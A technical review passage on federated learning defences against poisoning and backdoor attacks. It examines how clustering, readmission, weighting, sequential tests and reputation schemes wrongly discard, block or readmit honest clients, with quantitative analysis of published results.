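FLAME discarded between 31.4% and 32.0% of honest clients on all four datasets in the study, including simple handwritten digits. The rate is probably this constant because of FLAME's settings. FLAME keeps one cluster, which must contain more than half of the clients, or at least 11 out of 20. If it keeps 11 of the 16 honest clients, it discards five, or 31%. Snowball, another clustering defence, has a setting for how many clients to keep, and its rate corresponds to keeping two of the 16 honest clients.

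FLAME also clips updates and adds noise, so not all of its lost accuracy comes from false removals. Snowball's results show the effect of the data distribution more clearly. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about five points below plain averaging with IID data (87.1%) and 35 points below with uneven data. If Snowball keeps the same number of clients in both cases, as its retention setting suggests, losing honest clients reduces accuracy far more when the remaining ones can't replace their data.

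FLAME performed much worse in tests by Dao and colleagues, also on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.5$. Attackers controlled 10% of 100 clients, and ten clients took part in each round. In rounds with at least one attacker, attackers would make up about 15% of the clients on average, so about 15% of updates discarded at random would be poisoned. Only 4.1% of the updates FLAME discarded were poisoned, or about one for every 23 honest updates. A fixed-trigger backdoor worked on 84.2% of triggered images under FLAME, compared with 58.2% under plain averaging.

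FLAME caught nearly every attacker in tests by Abacha and colleagues. One possible reason is that their attackers trained for five passes over their data while honest clients trained for two, which would make the poisoned updates easier to spot. Ye and colleagues found that FLAME failed against attackers who trained for one pass but succeeded against those who trained for three or more. A low rate of missed attackers in one study may therefore not carry over to subtler attacks.

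An average rate can also hide how unevenly false removals are spread across clients. Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST with ten clients per round over 200 rounds, and it rejected 13.5% of honest updates across six attacks. Five of the data partitions, each assigned to one client, supplied 6.5% of the honest updates but accounted for 33.2% of the false removals. FedMAST rejected 69% of the honest updates from these partitions and about 10% of the others.

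Rare classes don't seem to explain the pattern. In a test with more uneven data ($\alpha = 0.3$), FedMAST rejected five honest clients 83% of the time, but their mix of classes was ordinary. The most common class made up 43% of their data on average, compared with 46% for all clients.

FedMAST's threshold may be part of the reason honest clients are discarded. FedMAST flags clients whose accumulated spectral score is above the 85th percentile, or above a fixed minimum if that is higher. When the percentile sets the threshold, about 15% of the clients with enough history are above it even if nobody is attacking. The score changes slowly, so the same clients are likely to stay above the threshold. A server that also blocked clients after repeated removals could soon lose them altogether.

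### What the model loses

If honest updates vary independently with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ updates has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Discarding nine of 20 honest clients at random raises this variance by a factor of

$$\frac{\sigma^2/11}{\sigma^2/20}=\frac{20}{11}\approx 1.82$$

The typical random error in the average grows by the square root of this, or about 35%. Some of that error cancels out over many rounds, because the discarded clients would push the average up in one round and down in another.

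However, a removal loop doesn't choose clients at random. Suppose only two of 20 clients have pictures of trucks. Each of their updates raises a parameter that helps the model recognise trucks by 1.0. Each of the other 18 lowers it by 0.05, because "truck" is never the right answer in their data. The average over all 20 is (2 − 0.9)/20 = +0.055. Without the two truck clients it is −0.05, so the model gets worse at recognising trucks. If the server discards the same two clients in every round, the errors add up.

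Main-task accuracy can hide this loss. If a model that is 80% accurate on every class completely stops recognising one of them, and the classes are equally common in the test data, its overall accuracy falls to 72% with ten classes but only to 79.2% with 100.

On FEMNIST, which has 62 classes, FLAME lost only 2.2 points of accuracy without an attack, despite its many false removals. If the classes were equally common, losing all accuracy on one of them would lower overall accuracy by about 1.2 points. The 2.2-point loss could therefore be spread across all writers or fall mainly on one or two characters.

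The same uncertainty applies to FedMAST's rejected clients. In the test at $\alpha = 0.3$, main-task accuracy fell only slightly, from 95.7% before the attack to 95.3% in the final round. Other clients could supply the same classes, so rejecting these clients did little harm to overall accuracy. But if their images were unusual in some other way, the model might work less well for those clients without much effect on the overall figure. Subramanian et al. and Abacha et al. report accuracy only for the whole test set, not for each class or client.

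### Giving rejected clients a second check

FedSurrogate clusters the updates using the five layers where clients differ most. It then gives each client an alignment score, based on how its model differs from the average model and on the direction of the average update. It averages this score over all rounds so far, so one unusual round need not get an honest client discarded.

A suspect returns to the average if its score is no higher than

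$$\varepsilon=\min\big(\zeta,\ \text{median score of the suspects}\big)$$

where $\zeta$ is a fixed limit. The paper contradicts itself here, because it describes honest clients as having high scores but readmits those with low ones. Anyone who reimplements the method would have to check which direction is right.

On CIFAR-10, raising $\zeta$ from 0.1 to 0.4 cut false removals from 24.7% to 3.7%, while the detection rate stayed at 99.8%. The detection rate began to fall at 0.5. Readmission added 1.56 percentage points to main-task accuracy, more than any other part of FedSurrogate.

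The median allows at most about half of the suspects to return. But whenever the median is below $\zeta$, about half do return, even if every suspect is an attacker. Keeping attackers out therefore depends on their scores being above $\zeta$.

FedSurrogate kept the backdoor's success rate below 1.6% when up to 35% of clients were attackers. The success rate rose to 15.3% with 40% attackers and 74.9% with 45% attackers, the proportion used in most MESAS tests. Abacha and colleagues attribute the failures to attackers that the defense missed, but they don't separate the effect of readmitting clients from that of the initial clustering.

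FedMAST has a more limited form of readmission. If fewer than five updates pass its main checks, the server readmits the least suspicious of the rejected ones until it has five, excluding those with the strongest evidence against them. It then uses the median of each parameter instead of the mean. This limits the damage if one of the readmitted clients is an attacker, but it also limits what an unusual honest client can contribute. During the LGA attack, FedMAST used the median in 98% of rounds.

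### Replacing only the suspect layers

FedSurrogate only partly discards the clients that fail its second check. For the five layers on which clients disagree most, it substitutes the same layers from the most similar trusted client. The rest of the suspect's model stays in the average, with a weight of 0.3 instead of 1.

The model keeps some of what an honest suspect has learned, but it also keeps any part of an attacker's backdoor that lies outside the replaced layers. The method also depends on finding a suitable donor. Choosing donors by the angle between updates gave 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.9% when choosing by Euclidean distance.

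An attack that concentrates its backdoor in a few critical layers was harder for FedSurrogate to isolate. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate fell to 95.5% and false removals rose to 16.4%. The backdoor worked on only 1.1% of triggered images, so the main harm from this attack was the removal of honest clients.

### Giving suspects less weight

A server can also keep every suspect's update but give it less weight. Suppose it trusts 11 of 20 clients and suspects the other nine. For different suspect weights, the table shows the variance of the average if all nine are honest, and their share of the total weight if all nine are attackers. The variance is relative to an equally weighted average of 20 honest clients.

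| Weight of each suspect | Variance if the suspects are honest | Attackers' share if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (removal) | 1.82 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1.26 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 1 (no defence) | 1.00 | 45% |

A weight of 0.3 avoids more than half of the extra variance but leaves attackers with a fifth of the total weight in the average. FedSurrogate gives readmitted clients a weight of 0.7, which offers little protection if the second check readmits an attacker by mistake.

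Weighting clients by suspicion can also favour the attackers. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that resemble the server's own. When Krauß and Dmitrienko built an attack that imitated honest updates in the last layer, FLTrust gave the poisoned updates more weight than the honest ones and gave seven of the eleven honest clients a weight of zero, although the backdoor was weak in that test. In other tests, FLTrust's weights were mostly between 0.001 and 0.03, which slowed training.

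GeminiGuard, the defence Lyu and colleagues propose, allows several clusters and removes only updates that are far from every cluster, so a group of honest clients with unusual data can remain as a cluster of its own. The server then runs the remaining models on about 50 clean examples and gives more weight to those whose hidden layers respond like the others'.

When each client had data from two classes, GeminiGuard limited the success rate of IBA, an attack that optimises its backdoor trigger, to 0.18% on CIFAR-10, compared with 31.7% for MESAS. Under three untargeted attacks, accuracy with GeminiGuard was between 62.5% and 62.9%, close to the 63.2% of plain averaging without an attack. GeminiGuard needs clean data on the server, though similar public datasets worked almost as well in tests.

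GeminiGuard still gives less weight to clients that behave unusually. An honest client whose model responds differently from the others may stay in the average with very little influence, while an attacker who imitates typical responses gets more. Lyu and colleagues tested the defence against such attackers and found that it still worked, but they don't report how much weight honest clients with unusual data received.

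Ye and colleagues suggest letting each client fine-tune the shared model on its own data, which can also weaken a backdoor. A discarded client could then recover some of what the shared model had lost, such as the ability to recognise trucks. Clients without truck pictures would still have a model that had never learned from any.

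## From one training round to the next: suspending and blocking clients

When a server discards a client's update, it usually suspends the client for that round only and lets it take part again in later rounds. A mistake then loses one update. Some defences also block clients, so that the server never selects them again. Blocking needs a second stopping rule, by which the server decides from the removal loop's results over many rounds whether the evidence against a client is strong enough.

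Blocking is useful because detection within a round is imperfect. If the server catches an attacker in 90% of rounds, about ten of the attacker's poisoned updates still enter the average in 100 rounds. Blocking the attacker after a few removals prevents most of these. But wrongly blocking an honest client permanently loses its data and makes it less safe to assume an honest majority in every later round.

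### Counting good and bad rounds

Adaptive Federated Averaging, whose removal loop uses a widening threshold, also estimates each client's chance $g$ of sending a good update, where "good" means only that the loop kept it. The server models $g$ with a Beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1 and has two parameters that work like counts of good and bad updates. Muñoz-González and colleagues start every client at Beta(3, 3), as if it had already sent three of each.

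After $a$ good and $b$ bad updates, the distribution is Beta(3 + $a$, 3 + $b$). The server blocks the client when

$$P(g\le 0.5)>0.95$$

This probability equals the chance of at least 3 + $a$ heads in 5 + $a$ + $b$ tosses of a fair coin. For a client with five bad rounds and no good ones, it is

$$1-\frac{1+10+45}{1024}\approx 0.945$$

A sixth bad round raises it to 0.967, so the server blocks the client. Muñoz-González and colleagues say five rounds are enough, and their results often show clients blocked at exactly five, perhaps because they number the first round zero. One passage in their paper also gives the threshold as 0.5, which would block a client after its first bad update.

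In tests with groups of 10 and 100 clients, 30% of them bad, the rule blocked every bad client on three of the four datasets, usually within ten rounds. On the fourth, CIFAR-10, it blocked all the clients that sent random updates and 90% to 100% of those that mislabelled their data. But it blocked only 20% of the clients with noisy images in the group of 10, and 2.7% in the group of 100. These misses did little harm, since even plain averaging was about as accurate with the noisy clients as without them.

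Muñoz-González and colleagues don't report how many honest clients the rule blocked, but they warn that a prior with smaller parameters makes such mistakes more likely. In a clean CIFAR-10 test with ten clients, their method had an error rate of 31.9%, compared with 30.1% for plain averaging. With 100 clients, the rates were almost the same. The gap with ten clients could come from wrongful blocks, ordinary removals or chance. The experiments split the data randomly and equally, so they provide little evidence about how the rule treats honest clients with unusual data.

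In effect, the Beta rule blocks clients that the loop removes more than half the time. The FedMAST defence removed 13.5% of honest updates overall. If every honest client faced that rate independently in each round, the Beta rule would block fewer than one in 10,000. But FedMAST repeatedly rejected the same few honest clients, removing 69% of the updates from five data partitions. At that rate, the Beta rule would block about half of the affected clients within 16 rounds.

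### Wald's sequential test

In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test, the classical method for deciding between two explanations as evidence arrives. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) later applied sequential testing to computer security in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, using it to identify remote computers that were scanning a network for weaknesses.

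To apply it here, suppose the removal loop flags an honest client in 13.5% of rounds and an attacker in 90%. After $b$ flagged and $a$ clear rounds, the server calculates how much more likely this record would be for an attacker than for an honest client:

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{0.9}{0.135}\right)^{b}\left(\frac{0.1}{0.865}\right)^{a}\approx 6.67^{\,b}\times 0.116^{\,a}$$

Let $\alpha$ be the acceptable chance of blocking an honest client and $\beta$ the acceptable chance of clearing an attacker. The server blocks the client if $\Lambda$ reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, clears it if $\Lambda$ falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise waits for another round. If both error rates are 1%, the limits are 99 and about 0.0101.

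Three flags in a row are enough to block a client, since they give a ratio of 296, compared with 44 for two. Three clear rounds are enough to acquit, since they give a ratio of 0.0015, compared with 0.0134 for two. A mixed record takes longer to resolve because a flag and a clear round nearly cancel out.

The limits are approximate because the ratio can jump well past them, as *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) explains. In this example the jumps make the test stricter than intended, so it would block about 0.4% of honest clients and acquit about 0.2% of attackers. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

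### Repeated flags are not independent evidence

The formula multiplies the evidence from each round, which is valid only if the rounds are independent and every honest client has the same chance of being flagged. *Multiple Hypothesis Tests Controlling Generalized Error Rates for Sequential Data* (2014) states this assumption. An honest client with unusual data violates it, because whatever caused the first flag is likely to cause the next one.

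FedMAST's results show how large the error can be. About 6.5% of honest updates came from the partitions with a 69% rejection rate, while the rate for the others was about 10%. If 6.5% of honest clients belong to the first group, the share of all honest clients with three flags in a row is

$$0.065\times 0.69^3+0.935\times 0.096^3\approx 2.2\%$$

The original calculation gives $0.135^3$, or 0.25%, which is a ninth as much. Three flags are therefore about 33 times as likely for an attacker as for an honest client, well short of the required 99. The original test would block a client in the unusual group about 87% of the time, despite its nominal error rate of 1%.

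Using the correct mixture of clients would raise the requirement to eight flags in a row. This would reduce wrongful blocks, but those that remained would still fall on the unusual clients. If the detector flags an honest client as often as it flags attackers, no number of repeated flags will distinguish that client from an attacker.

The server needs a different kind of evidence. *TrustFed* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a lightweight audit over several rounds to estimate how likely clients are to be malicious. Once that probability passes a threshold, the server pauses training and asks the suspects for records that let it reproduce their training. It expels only those that fail this second audit. This could clear a client that trained honestly on unusual data. However, an earlier audit method with the same aim required clients to hand over their original data, which defeats the main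 purpose of federated learning.

### Learning normal behaviour over several rounds

A server can also use past rounds to learn what honest updates look like. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) begins with 5, 10 or 15 "safe rounds", which are assumed to be free of attacks. In each one, the server measures the cosine similarity between the clients' last-layer updates, splits the clients into two clusters and keeps the larger, denser one. It records the mean and standard deviation of that cluster's similarities, then averages each over the safe rounds to get $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

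In later rounds, the server gives each client a similarity score $s_i$ and keeps its update if

$$\frac{|s_i-\mu|}{\sigma}\le z$$

where $z$ is a fixed limit. The comparison no longer depends on the other clients' spread in the current round, so a group of attackers cannot hide by inflating it. GShield doesn't block anyone, and a client that fails in one round can pass in the next.

The experiments used 50 clients with non-IID data, and half of the clients were selected in each round. Attackers relabelled examples of one class as another. The table shows the share of test examples from the attacked class that the model classified correctly when 25% of clients were malicious. "Best other" is the highest result among Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and FLAME.

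| Dataset | GShield, 5 safe rounds | Best other | GShield, 15 safe rounds | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 (network traffic) | 76.8% | 0.2% | 62.3% | 2.4% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network traffic) | 83.7% | 59.9% | 91.2% | 58.1% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.3% | 88.8% | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.9% | 87.3% | 88.4% | 86.9% |

GShield did best in every case, though its lead on FashionMNIST was much smaller than the 412% improvement stated in the paper's text. A longer safe phase helped on two datasets and hurt on the other two, so collecting more clean rounds doesn't reliably produce a better profile.

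A likely weakness of GShield is that it always splits the clients in two during the safe rounds, even though it assumes they are all honest. The profile describes only the larger cluster. Honest clients outside it are excluded from the average from the start, and their later updates will probably look abnormal too. Leaving them out also makes $\sigma$ too small, which increases false removals. Sameera and colleagues don't count these false removals.

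The profile also stays fixed after the safe phase, although honest updates change as the model improves. Sameera and colleagues leave updating the profile to future work, along with tests against backdoors and adaptive attackers.

### Inspecting clients only after an alarm

*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Buyukates and colleagues, 2023) uses past rounds to decide whether to look for attackers. The server compares each client's model with the one that client sent in the previous round and with the previous global model. If any cosine similarity is below 0.5, the server raises an alarm. Otherwise it averages all the updates. To save time, it compares only the second-to-last layer.

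After an alarm, the server measures each model's distance from the previous global model and removes every client whose distance is above

$$\text{mean}+\lambda\times\text{standard deviation}$$

The method makes one removal pass, and the clients it removes can return in the next round. It therefore suspends clients rather than blocking them, despite the paper's title.

In tests with ten clients, four of them malicious, the alarm was correct in at least 93% of rounds. Attackers were present throughout, so this figure mainly measures missed attacks and gives little information about false alarms in clean rounds. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 gave the best results. At that setting, in a 100-round test where attackers sent random parameters, the server found all 400 malicious models and removed no honest ones.

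Such a low $\lambda$ makes sense when 40% of the clients are attackers, because masking would let a group that large pass a limit of three standard deviations. But in a clean round with normally distributed distances, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 would remove about 31% of honest clients. Han and colleagues prove an upper bound on this rate, but at 0.5 the bound is 70%. Honest clients therefore depend almost entirely on the alarm for protection.

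The alarm may also miss subtle attacks, because it compares the layer's parameters rather than their updates, and the parameters change little from round to round once training is under way. An update perpendicular to the global model's parameters in that layer would have to be 1.7 times as long as those parameters to lower the similarity to 0.5. Han and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt to the defence, but suggest changes that might help if they do.

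They also tested attacks that occurred in only 10, 40 or 70 rounds and reported little loss of accuracy, which is encouraging for deployments where attacks are rare. Clients can also verify a cryptographic proof that the server ran the checks correctly, without seeing one another's models. Producing the proof took 33 to 100 seconds, depending on the model, and verifying it took three milliseconds. The server could still remove an honest client, but that client would know that the server had followed the stated rule.

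### Clients the server rarely selects

Evidence builds up slowly in large systems. If a server selects ten of 1,000 clients per round, each client takes part about once every 100 rounds. Adaptive Federated Averaging leaves a client's record unchanged when it doesn't take part, so collecting six bad updates from one attacker would take about 600 rounds. Wald's test would need about 300 rounds in the earlier example. Training may finish before either rule can block any client.

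Methods that compare a client with its own past face a similar problem because the stored model may be badly out of date. Han and colleagues suggest using the latest global model instead, including for clients that take part only once. The check can then still run, but it can no longer detect a sudden change in one client's behaviour.

Random selection can also make an honest client's record misleading. If 30 of 100 clients are attackers and the server picks ten, attackers will be a majority in about 4% of rounds and exactly half in another 10%. A defence that keeps the larger cluster may then flag the honest clients and record the attackers as honest. *DROP* (2025) estimates that in some settings attackers could be the majority in about a third of rounds. Its server lowers a suspect's influence gradually over several rounds to limit the damage from one bad draw.

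### Attackers who start late

A long honest record can protect a client that later turns malicious. Under the Beta rule, the server blocks a client with 20 good rounds only after its 33rd bad update in a row. The removal loop may discard most of those updates, but any it misses are included in the average and count as good behaviour.

Wald's test is even easier to exploit if the server stops monitoring acquitted clients, because three clear rounds are enough for an acquittal. The server can instead acquit no one and block a client whenever $\Lambda$ reaches $1/\alpha$. If the model of honest behaviour is correct, the chance of ever blocking an honest client is still at most $\alpha$. But earlier clear rounds continue to count in the client's favour, so after 20 of them the server would need 26 flags in a row to block the client.

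A standard remedy from quality control is the cumulative sum method, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It tracks the logarithm of Wald's ratio but resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, so earlier good behaviour can't offset later flags. With a blocking limit of 99, three flags in a row are again enough to block a client, however long it has behaved well.

The drawback is that the server will eventually block every honest client if training continues long enough. A client flagged independently in 13.5% of rounds would be blocked after about 420 rounds of participation on average, and one flagged in 69% of rounds after about six. A way to readmit honest clients therefore becomes more important when the server reacts faster to late attackers.

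### Routes back for blocked clients

In Adaptive Federated Averaging, the server never selects a blocked client again, so the client can't send the good updates that would improve its record. A server could occasionally request an update from a blocked client and test that update without including it in the average. This would help a client whose problem was temporary, such as a faulty sensor, but a client with permanently unusual data would probably fail the same test again.

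*Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) replaces blocking with a reputation that affects how often the server selects a client. The server has a sample of clients measure the new global model's prediction error on their own data, and never examines individual updates. If the average error has risen by more than 25%, the server restores the last approved model and multiplies the reputation of every client that trained in that round by 0.85. After a successful round, it multiplies the training clients' reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1.

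An honest client can therefore recover after sharing a round with an attacker. Under these settings, a client's reputation falls over time only if more than about 53% of its rounds fail. In the experiments, the server trained six of 12 clients per round, and one of the 12 was an attacker. If the server selected clients at random, an honest client would share about 45% of its rounds with the attacker, which is few enough for its reputation to recover. With two attackers, it would at first share 73% of its rounds with at least one of them, so honest clients' reputations would fall too until the server selected the attackers less often.

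When the attacker sent random noise, accuracy stayed near 80%, about the same as without an attack, while plain averaging failed completely. But a backdoor that doesn't affect ordinary inputs would not raise the measured error, so the client that planted it would keep a perfect reputation.

In *FLARE*, Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) argue against permanent exclusion because an honest client may have a poor connection or rare data. Their server scores clients on the consistency of their updates, their distance from other clients' updates, and how regularly they take part. It trusts clients above a threshold, gives less influence to those between half the threshold and the threshold, and excludes those below half. A client's score falls faster than it recovers, which is meant to stop attackers from alternating between good and bad behaviour.

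Reputation scores that recover after good rounds deter frequent attacks more than occasional ones. For example, if a bad round lowers a client's score by 0.10 and a good round raises it by 0.05, an attacker can misbehave in just under a third of its rounds without losing reputation over time. An honest client flagged in more than a third of its rounds would gradually lose reputation and eventually be excluded.

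An excluded client's return is also less certain than the paper suggests. In FLARE's pseudocode, clients below the exclusion limit lose more reputation every round, even when the server doesn't select them. Low reputation also makes selection less likely, and taking part less often lowers one of the scores. An excluded client can recover if the server selects it and its new update scores well, but recovery becomes less likely the longer it waits. Younesi and colleagues illustrate the recovery of a noisy but honest client.

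Easy re-entry can help attackers too. FLARE assumes that clients can't forge identities. If they could, a blocked attacker could register again with a clean record, while an honest hospital or bank using its real name would remain blocked.
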